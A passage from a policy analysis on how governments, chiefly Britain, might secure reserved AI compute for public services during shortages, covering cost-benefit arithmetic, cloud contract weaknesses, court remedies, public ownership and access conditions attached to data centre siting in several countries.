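The reserve's everyday users must also be able to stop using it. If the NHS came to depend on it for routine work, the government couldn't move that capacity to emergency services without causing a second shortage. The government should therefore fill the reserve mainly with research and other jobs that can wait for weeks.

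### When the reserve is worth buying

A government can compare the cost of a reserve with the loss it would prevent. The calculation needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance of a serious shortage in a given year.
- *L* is the loss the country would suffer in a shortage without this compute.
- *q* is the chance that the supplier honours the contract when the shortage comes.
- *C* is the yearly cost of the reserve.
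- *V* is the yearly value of its ordinary use.

Without a reserve, the expected loss each year is *p* × *L*. With one, the government pays *C* − *V*, and still suffers the loss if there is a shortage and the supplier doesn't deliver, which adds *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. The reserve is the cheaper choice if:

*q* × *p* × *L* > *C* − *V*

Suppose public bodies use four fifths of the 10,000 H100s, so that *C* − *V* is $83 million. The table shows how large the loss has to be before the reserve is worth buying.

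| Yearly chance of a shortage | If the contract is 90% reliable | If it is 50% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9.2 billion | $16.5 billion |
| 5% | $1.8 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 10% | $0.9 billion | $1.7 billion |

The chance *p* of a shortage severe enough to justify a reserve is probably much lower than the nearly 30% we would get by counting the widespread cloud shortages of 2020 and 2026, because neither is known to have stopped essential public services in Britain.

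The loss is even harder to estimate. The NHS in England spends roughly £200 billion a year. If losing AI for a month wasted a tenth of that month's spending, the loss would be about £1.7 billion, enough to justify the reserve at a 5% yearly chance of a shortage and 90% reliability. If it wasted only a hundredth, the reserve would look like poor value. Whether to buy therefore depends mainly on how much hospitals come to rely on AI, and ministers could start with a smaller reserve and add to it as that reliance grows.

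The reserve could look better than it is if *L* includes all losses from the shortage rather than only those that these 10,000 accelerators would prevent, or if *q* reflects how the supplier behaves in normal times rather than in a crisis. A company that has delivered on time for ten years may still fail to deliver during a shortage, because the event that causes the shortage may also cause it to break the contract.

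### How the contract can fail

The standard agreements give a buyer much less security than the word "reserved" implies. AWS can end its customer agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A request is weaker than an order, so an American official might not need a formal legal power to interrupt a foreign customer's service. AWS can also suspend a customer immediately if the customer's use could expose AWS to liability, which might well cover a risk of breaking sanctions.

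The financial remedies are small. AWS's only liability for unavailable services is service credits, and it caps its other liabilities at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under AWS's *Prior Version(s) of Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement*, credits don't entitle the customer to a refund, and the customer must claim them by the end of the second billing cycle after the failure. A discount on next month's bill is little use to a hospital that has cancelled operations, and it gives the supplier little reason to keep its promise if another customer offers twice the price.

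These are terms for ordinary customers, and a government spending $413 million a year could demand better ones. British public bodies often buy through G-Cloud, a framework of agreed contracts with cloud suppliers. The terms that AWS (2022) filed for G-Cloud 13 still let the company change or discontinue its services, usually with 12 months' notice if the change was material. The framework's terms override a supplier's if the two conflict, but a place on the framework doesn't reserve any servers.

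A government that negotiates its own contract would need to deal with several other weaknesses:

- **Vague promises.** AstraZeneca owed the EU only its "best reasonable efforts", and Google describes its future reservations as giving "very high assurance". A government should ask for a fixed number of machines, in a stated place, from a stated date, and for a rule about which customers lose capacity first.
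- **Force majeure.** This clause excuses a supplier from performing because of events beyond its control. It often covers power failures, embargoes and government orders, which are also likely causes of a compute shortage. The buyer can try to exclude a shortage of chips or power from the clause, but few suppliers would accept responsibility for disobeying their own government.
- **Insolvency.** A bankrupt supplier may stop work, and its lenders may have first claim on the chips. When the British IT company 2e2 collapsed in 2013, its administrators asked data centre customers for nearly £1 million to keep the sites running. For the reserve of H100s, paying 25% to 30% of a two-year contract in advance would put between $207 million and $248 million at risk.
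- **Export controls.** A supplier may sign a contract for servers it hasn't yet installed. Stanford HAI reports that American controls on Nvidia chips significantly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Capacity that already exists is safer than capacity the supplier hopes to build.

A contract can also fail because the supplier's home government lawfully orders it to serve someone else. American law shields a company from damages if it displaces customers to fill a priority order. Stanford HAI reports that AWS and Microsoft have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. But an order to put American hospitals first might reduce European service without suspending it, so the promise might not apply.

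### Getting a court to act in time

An English court can order a supplier to keep supplying during a shortage. In November 1973, during the oil crisis, VIP Petroleum tried to stop supplying Sky Petroleum, a chain of filling stations with a long-term contract. The High Court granted a temporary injunction because Sky had little prospect of finding petrol elsewhere. A hospital network without another source of compute could make the same argument, and courts can hear urgent applications within days.

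A cap on damages may even help the government get an injunction. In AB v CD (2014), the Court of Appeal held that a clause limiting damages can be a reason to grant one, because money might not properly compensate the customer. But an injunction can only enforce the rights that the contract gives. If the supplier may end the contract with 30 days' notice, a court is unlikely to make it keep supplying for a year. The government should remove that right from the contract before it argues about the size of the damages.

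Enforcing an injunction abroad is harder. A court in London can fine a company's British subsidiary and punish its directors in Britain, but it can't send anyone to reconfigure a server in Virginia. The government might have to start again in an American court, which wouldn't order the company to disobey a valid American priority order. A foreign contract may be enforceable in time against a supplier that is seeking a higher price, but this is much less likely if the supplier is obeying its own government.

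### Several suppliers, or racks at home

Splitting the reserve between suppliers makes a total failure less likely. Suppose each supplier has an 80% chance of delivering. With a single supplier, the government has a 20% chance of getting nothing. If it orders 5,000 accelerators from each of two suppliers, and their failures are independent, that chance falls to 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

On average the government still receives 8,000 accelerators. The benefit of splitting comes from using the first few thousand for the most important work. If 5,000 accelerators would prevent 80% of the loss, the two contracts together have an effective *q* of about 90%:

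0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.896

Here 0.64 is the chance that both suppliers deliver, and 0.32 is the chance that only one does.

The gain is smaller if both suppliers are American. Suppose half of each supplier's 20% risk comes from an American order that would stop both of them, and the rest from problems of its own. The chance of getting nothing is then about 11%, and the effective *q* is 85%. A second American company helps if the first goes bankrupt or its data centre breaks down, but protection against an American order requires a supplier from another country, and perhaps one that doesn't depend on American software. Such a supplier may be smaller and more likely to go bankrupt.

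Placing the reserve on racks in Britain should also raise *q*, because an American order covering only servers on American soil wouldn't affect the reserve. The increase would be greatest with a local operator or a disconnected system.

Under the decision rule, if local racks raise *q* from 70% to 85%, the yearly chance of a shortage is 5% and the loss would be $2 billion, then location is worth $15 million a year (0.15 × 0.05 × $2 billion). These inputs are guesses, but the example shows how location could add to a contract's value without replacing the contract.

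The extra security need not cost more. AWS charges $4.72 an hour for an H100 in London and $5.191 in Northern Virginia, so the 10,000-chip reserve would be about $41 million a year cheaper in London. Electricity is far more expensive in Britain, but AWS bases these prices on supply and demand. But AWS doesn't sell capacity blocks with its newest Nvidia chips in London, so a government that insisted on data centres in Britain might have to accept older chips or pay a supplier to install new ones.

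### What governments have signed

Most publicly announced agreements between governments and AI companies don't reserve compute for a shortage. Britain's July 2025 memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, for example, covers cooperation on AI in public services and possible investment in infrastructure, but isn't legally binding.

OpenAI announced Stargate UK two months later. It planned to explore taking up to 8,000 GPUs from Nscale at first, and perhaps 31,000 later. OpenAI would have been the customer, so the project would not have given ministers any capacity by itself. OpenAI has since shelved the project, as Stanford HAI reports, and has distanced itself from large projects in Norway and the United States.

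Stanford HAI counted 18 partnerships in the OpenAI for Countries programme in June 2026. About half involved Stargate data centres, and six covered only education. Iceland gained access in return for data that helps OpenAI's models with Icelandic. These partnerships can bring benefits, and Stanford HAI finds that many corporate sovereignty schemes give local developers their first access to GPUs. But better access in normal times doesn't guarantee a country priority in a shortage.

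Purchasing agreements are more binding, but they often concern price. Britain's One Government Value Agreement with AWS gives public bodies discounts by treating them as one large customer. The discounts don't reserve servers for a shortage, though the agreement could be a starting point for negotiating priority.

India has gone further, committing $1.3 billion to expand infrastructure and subsidise compute, according to DSIT. Under this programme, private cloud companies have offered more than 38,000 GPUs at agreed prices, and the government pays part of the bill for start-ups and researchers. This is closer to a reservation because it concerns actual chips in India. But the scheme is meant to give start-ups and researchers cheap access, and it would need new rules before it could put hospitals first.

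The clearest binding deals are for defence and intelligence. Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google in 2025 for a separate, secure cloud. Stanford HAI lists AWS's infrastructure for British intelligence agencies among clouds that run disconnected from the company's global network. These systems give the state its own capacity, so it doesn't compete with other customers day to day. Other parts of government could buy something similar, but they would pay for separation that much of their work doesn't need.

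### Owning the machines instead

A government can avoid many of these contractual problems by buying the chips itself. DSIT puts the price of an H100 at up to £36,000, so 10,000 would cost up to £360 million. At $1.33 to the pound, renting the same number at AWS's London price would cost that much in about 14 months. The government would also have to pay for the building, networking, electricity and staff, but it could use the chips for several years.

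The government put £225 million into Isambard-AI, for example, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. If the chips run continuously for five years, that is about 94p per chip-hour before electricity and staff. This is roughly a quarter of AWS's price for an H100 in London, although a supercomputer for researchers doesn't provide the back-up sites and round-the-clock support that a hospital would expect from a cloud company.

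Canada is considering a much larger public purchase. DCD's *Canada puts out Advanced Procurement Notice for data center in Ontario* gives an estimated cost of CA$1.5 billion to CA$1.85 billion. At 72 American cents to the Canadian dollar, that equals two to two and a half years of payments for the example reserve with H200s. Ownership compares well with the reserve only if the estimate includes the chips, since chips and other IT equipment make up most of the cost of an AI data centre. Canada has no compute from the project yet, because an advance notice only informs suppliers of what a government may buy.

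Ownership brings risks that a rental contract would leave with the supplier. The machines become outdated, the state has to find engineers, and a large site takes years to build. If demand is lower than expected, the government can't quickly cut its costs. The government also still depends on foreign companies for chips and repairs, as Kazakhstan's delayed supercomputer shows. But once the machines are running, no supplier can sell time on them to a higher bidder.

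Public ownership doesn't create spare capacity. According to DSIT, demand for a publicly funded British AI cluster exceeded its capacity by 350% in one year. The department wants a "prioritised access model" because the planned public supercomputers won't be able to serve everyone. In a shortage, ministers would have to take computing time away from researchers who had been promised it, but they could do so without winning a lawsuit or persuading a foreign company. In March 2020 the American government and its partners made some of the world's largest supercomputers available for COVID-19 research within weeks, and many of those machines already belonged to the government.

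## Making access a condition of building

A government can offer developers something other than money in exchange for compute. Developers need planning permission and a grid connection, and they often want tax relief, so the host state can make access to compute a condition of granting them. The developer's promise of access is then a siting condition. It combines location and contract, which Alderson treats as alternatives, because the location gives the government something to bargain with and the contract sets out what it gets.

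In a shortage, the value of such a promise depends on who can claim compute under it, how much they can have, what they pay and what triggers the claim. It also depends on who enforces the promise and whether it binds a later owner or tenant. Governments and developers in Britain, Australia, Brazil, Norway and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have all linked data centres to compute access in some way, but have left many of these questions open.

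### Britain's offer of faster power

The fifth test of the Data Centre Covenant is headed "Strengthen Britain's security". According to Bot Mutiny, to pass this test a data centre should give the NHS and other public services secure and reliable access to compute. It should also work with the National Cyber Security Centre, share information with the government and join official exercises on prioritising essential services.

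Access is a weaker promise than priority, because even an on-demand customer has access until capacity runs short. The test does not appear to set an amount, a price or a place in the queue. In its introduction, HM Treasury links its 6 GW estimate to "secure access to AI models locally" but does not give anyone a claim on that capacity.

The exercises could be more useful, because Britain has no standing procedure for ranking users of compute, though it has one for mobile phones. Emergency responders can register their SIM cards in the Mobile Telecommunication Privileged Access Scheme, and if an emergency overloads the networks, the police can ask operators to prioritise calls from those phones. The list of users, the rule for when to activate the scheme and the technical means of doing so are all in place beforehand. An exercise with cloud companies would quickly show which of these are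 missing for compute.

In return, the government offers four kinds of help to sites with enough "strategic value":

- It will reserve and reallocate grid connections, including capacity that becomes free when other projects leave the queue.
- It will work with the network companies to find places where power may be available before 2030.
- It will help strategic data centres take over connection contracts that other data centres hold for dates before 2030.
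- In exceptional cases, it will let a site generate its own power until the grid connection is ready.

This offer is valuable because Nscale's site in Essex could not get enough power from the grid until the 2030s. But the Covenant is voluntary, as Clark and colleagues point out. HM Treasury only encourages most data centres to meet the tests, while strategic ones "must meet" them "to qualify for additional government action". The Covenant does not define "strategic" or state a penalty for a company that gets its connection and then breaks its promise.

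The government said it would publish the definition and further criteria "in due course", but does not seem to have done so by early December. Ministers have a lot of freedom over what to include. In March, the UK Government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026) proposed removing speculative projects from the grid queue and reserving future capacity for strategic users, including data centres. The lawyer Whiter, in *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*, explains that central government, not the regulators, will decide which projects qualify. The ministers who want compute for the NHS will therefore also control access to the reserved grid capacity, which is the benefit developers want most.

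Ministers might not make access to compute a condition of building. *Data Centre Covenant* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the government offering faster delivery "in return for responsible development that delivers lasting benefits for communities". City AM's *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (2026) lists jobs, investment, and energy and water standards among the conditions, but not access to compute. Local opposition to data centres is strong, so ministers have a political reason to care more about those conditions than about compute.

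UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026) reports that a cross-party committee of MPs began examining the draft planning statement for data centres on 4 December. The committee will recommend changes to the draft, and could suggest that ministers consider access to compute when they decide on the largest sites. Its stated concerns so far are investment, communities, energy and the environment.

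### Voluntary access in Australia

The Australian government's data centre principles of March 2026 favour projects that offer compute to local innovators. This would mainly help people who struggle to afford compute in normal times, such as start-up founders. It would not necessarily help a hospital in a shortage, and the principles do not guarantee Australians a fixed share of a site's compute.

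Australia has since moved towards compulsory rules on other matters. According to *The Sustainable Data Centre Action Plan* (Victorian Government, 2026), the prime minister and state and territory leaders agreed in August 2026 that large data centres need mandatory national standards on energy, water and land use. Access to compute is not on that list, so a developer might have to limit its water use by law but remain free to sell all its compute abroad.

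Even the energy rules met resistance. Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* (2026) reports that Queensland and the Northern Territory claimed victory after the prime minister softened a proposal. In September, the federal government began a wider consultation on AI training and large data centres with PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), so it could still make access a firmer condition.

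### A tenth of the capacity for Brazil

In September 2025, Brazil's President Lula created a tax regime called Redata by provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but needs Congress's approval to last. The regime suspended several federal taxes on data centre equipment. In return, a company had to make at least 10% of the capacity it installed under the scheme available to the domestic market, or 8% in the north, northeast and centre-west, and spend money on research in Brazil. A company that broke these commitments would owe the suspended taxes.

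Tax officials can enforce a percentage much more easily than a promise of "reliable access". But a share for the domestic market doesn't give any particular Brazilian buyer priority. A bank in São Paulo could buy the whole 10% at the market price and leave nothing for a hospital.

The share may also be too small to make a difference. In the earlier example, country A hosted 100 MW, and its users got about 33 MW when the company rationed everyone equally. A 10% rule would guarantee them only 10 MW, so it would change nothing. It would help A's users only if A hosted more than about 330 MW. Brazil's rule was therefore best suited to very large sites that serve mostly foreign customers.

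Developers of such sites could instead use export processing zones, which have separate tax relief for companies that serve customers abroad. TikTok's planned data centre in the state of Ceará is in one of these zones. Redata expired in February 2026. The lower house of Congress had passed a bill to replace it, but the Senate did not vote in time.

### Who comes first at Stargate Norway

OpenAI made a more explicit promise of priority in July 2025, when it announced Stargate Norway, a planned 230 MW data centre near Narvik. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker were to build it, and aimed to install 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. OpenAI said Norway's AI start-ups and researchers would get priority access, and surplus capacity would go to public and private users in Britain, the Nordic countries and northern Europe.

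On these terms, a British ministry could have used the site, but only after the Norwegians. Supporters of domestic capacity have this kind of advantage in mind. However, OpenAI presented the promise as part of the companies' own plans, not as a condition of a permit, and stated no amount, price or penalty. OpenAI was also going to be the site's first large customer, and the announcement left it unclear whether Norwegian users would have come ahead of OpenAI or only ahead of other customers for the capacity OpenAI didn't need.

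OpenAI has since distanced itself from the project. Microsoft had already signed a five-year agreement worth about $6.2 billion in September 2025 for capacity that Nscale and Aker were building at Narvik. If the site is full, Microsoft can rely on its contract, while a start-up in Oslo has only an announcement by a company no longer closely involved. Microsoft does not appear to have promised Norwegian users priority on its own servers.

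### Who divides the chips in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology company, is building it, mostly for American companies to use. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country.

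G42's share would be up to 100,000 chips a year. That is half the number the whole British public sector might need in 2030, on DSIT's figures. G42 would also control its own chips, so it wouldn't have to ask an American company for priority. This is a much stronger position than the Norwegian start-ups have.

But the division is better evidence of American leverage than of the UAE's. The UAE could offer land, energy and a lot of money, and it agreed to invest in data centres in the United States, but Washington could refuse to export the chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about a third of the yearly amount Reuters had reported. The two governments do not appear to have published a full agreement, so it is hard to know what G42 could do if Washington approved fewer chips than G42 expected.

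### The terms compared

| Question | Britain | Australia | Brazil | Norway | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is entitled? | The NHS and other public services | Local innovators | The domestic market | Norwegian start-ups and researchers | G42 |
| How much? | Not stated | No fixed share | 10%, or 8% in some regions | Not stated | Reportedly a fifth of the chips |
| At what price? | Not stated | Not fixed | Not fixed, so probably the market price | Not stated | G42 pays for its chips |
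| In what event? | Not stated, though exercises would cover emergencies | No emergency needed | No emergency needed | No emergency needed | No emergency needed |
| Who enforces it? | Ministers, who can refuse help with the grid | The government, which can favour other projects | Tax authorities, which can reclaim the tax | Nobody named | The US government, through export licences |
| Does it bind a later owner or tenant? | Not stated | Not stated | It binds the company with the tax relief | Apparently not | American export rules still apply to the chips |

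Only Brazil and the UAE specify amounts of compute, and neither amount is for public services in an emergency. Britain has chosen the users who would matter most in a shortage but has not said what they would get. None of the five arrangements gives a hospital a stated amount of compute ahead of other customers when capacity runs short.

### Before construction and after

A government is in the best position to obtain a promise of priority access before construction begins, when the developer still needs its approval, can redesign the project around the condition and has not yet sold the capacity. The developer can then write the condition into its contracts with lenders and tenants, so they know what they are accepting. A government that waited two years would have to ask the company to take servers away from customers who had already paid for them.

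The economist Raymond Vernon described almost the reverse in 1971. A mining company could demand generous terms before it invested, because it could still go elsewhere. Once it had built the mine, it could not move it, and the host government often raised taxes or changed the terms. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain". The Carnegie argument that sunk capital gives a host leverage over a data centre follows the same logic.

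Both patterns can hold for data centres. Before construction, a government can offer something in exchange for a promise of access, though the developer can still walk away. After construction, the developer can't easily move the data centre, but the government has less to offer and must rely more on threats. If the government gets a written promise before construction, it can use its power afterwards to enforce that promise, which will alarm other investors less than a new demand would.

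Enforcing an access condition depends on the government keeping a benefit it can withdraw. A grid connection is a poor one, because the developer gets nearly all the value on the day the power arrives. Ministers would be reluctant to disconnect a working data centre for failing to serve the NHS, since that would leave even less compute for everyone. Brazil's tax relief was better because officials could demand the money back without shutting down the servers.

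Britain could copy this with its AI Growth Zones, where the UK Government offers lower operating costs as well as faster planning and access to power. A discount of £10 per megawatt-hour of electricity would save a data centre that draws 500 MW all year about £44 million a year (500 × 8,760 × £10). If the discount depended on keeping a promise about compute, the operator would have a reason to keep that promise every year, not just until the site opened.

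### Tenants and later owners

The company that promises access may have no compute to give. At Loughton, a promise from Nscale to serve the NHS would have been of little use unless Nscale had written the same duty into its contract with Microsoft or kept some servers for itself.

The government would often not know which companies it needed to bind. More than two fifths of Britain's planned capacity has no announced tenant, according to an analysis by Science Works reported in City AM. The government would have to require each developer to pass the condition on to future tenants, and each tenant to pass it on to any company it let use the servers. Otherwise, the government could lose its promised access when the developer signed its first lease.

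English planning law offers a partial solution. Under section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, a planning agreement can bind later owners of the land as well as the developer that signed it. But a company that only rents computing time has no interest in the land, so the agreement would not bind it directly.

Planning law also limits what a council may accept in return for permission. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled against a council in Gloucestershire that had approved a wind turbine partly because the developer promised 4% of its turnover to a community fund. The court held that the promise was not a proper planning consideration, because developers can't buy planning permission. A council that approved a data centre because of a promise of cheap compute for the NHS might lose a similar case, though it could argue that the compute comes from the building itself, whereas the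 fund had nothing to do with how the developer used the land.

The Covenant mostly avoids this problem by attaching its tests to government help rather than to a council's permission. Ministers could add a separate contract in which the developer promises a stated amount of compute and pays a large sum if it or its tenants fail to deliver. The contract could also forbid the developer from selling the site unless the buyer accepts the same terms. It would still be exposed to foreign orders and insolvency, as would a ministry's ordinary purchase contracts.

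### How much a host can ask

Governments have good reason to ask for compute, because data centres bring few permanent jobs. Clark and colleagues report that a £10 billion campus in Blyth, Northumberland, should directly create 400 full-time jobs on site, or £25 million of investment per job.

A developer could afford a modest condition. The example reserve of 10,000 high-end GPUs would need about 10 MW by DSIT's conversion, or 2% of a 500 MW site. By the Carnegie researchers' figures, 10 MW of recent Nvidia chips could earn about $240 million a year, while a year's delay would cost a 500 MW American site about $2.75 billion over its life. If the government could bring the connection forward by a year, the developer could give away the 10 MW for 11 years and still come out slightly ahead.

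The developer would lose far less if the NHS paid the market price and claimed the servers only in a shortage. The calculation overstates the developer's gain from opening a year earlier in Britain, because electricity costs much more there than in America and profits would be lower. Connecting a data centre early may also make a factory or housing development wait longer. Ministers could instead sell the early connection and spend the money on a contract for compute, in Britain or elsewhere, so that they would at least know how much they were paying for it.

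The main argument against heavy conditions is that developers can build elsewhere. Compare the Cloud's *UK Sovereign AI Push Runs Into Its Own Energy Policy* calls AI infrastructure "economically mobile" and notes that data centres can't use a British scheme that cuts energy costs for other industries.

Britain's neighbours may soon offer developers better terms. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would require each member state to designate at least one zone for faster data centre construction, according to *If you build it, will they come?* by the law firm BCLP. The EU could also label a project "strategic" if it addresses a major shortage of compute. A developer that disliked Britain's terms would then have at least 27 EU zones to choose from.

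Uncertainty may deter investors more than a small, fixed obligation would. Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* reports that lawyers expect the unclear conditions to complicate developers' decisions. A bank can work out what a site would lose by reserving 2% of its capacity, but not what it would lose under a duty to provide "reliable access" that ministers might later decide means half the building. A precise condition would therefore be better for both the lender and the hospital.

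The government's leverage also depends on demand for compute, because a developer without customers gains much less from an early connection. Science Works found that only 13% of planned British capacity is under construction, and Will Stone, who contributed to the analysis, told City AM that "demand for UK compute might be low". But a developer without customers might welcome the NHS as a first tenant, because a long contract with a reliable payer would help it borrow. The government might then get better terms by offering to buy compute than by demanding access to it.

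Ministers also can't count on having the same leverage over every kind of site. If British banks need a data centre nearby, its developer can't easily build it in Sweden instead and may accept strict conditions, but the site would mostly serve British customers even without them. A giant training site could provide much more spare capacity in a shortage, but its developer can more easily choose another country.
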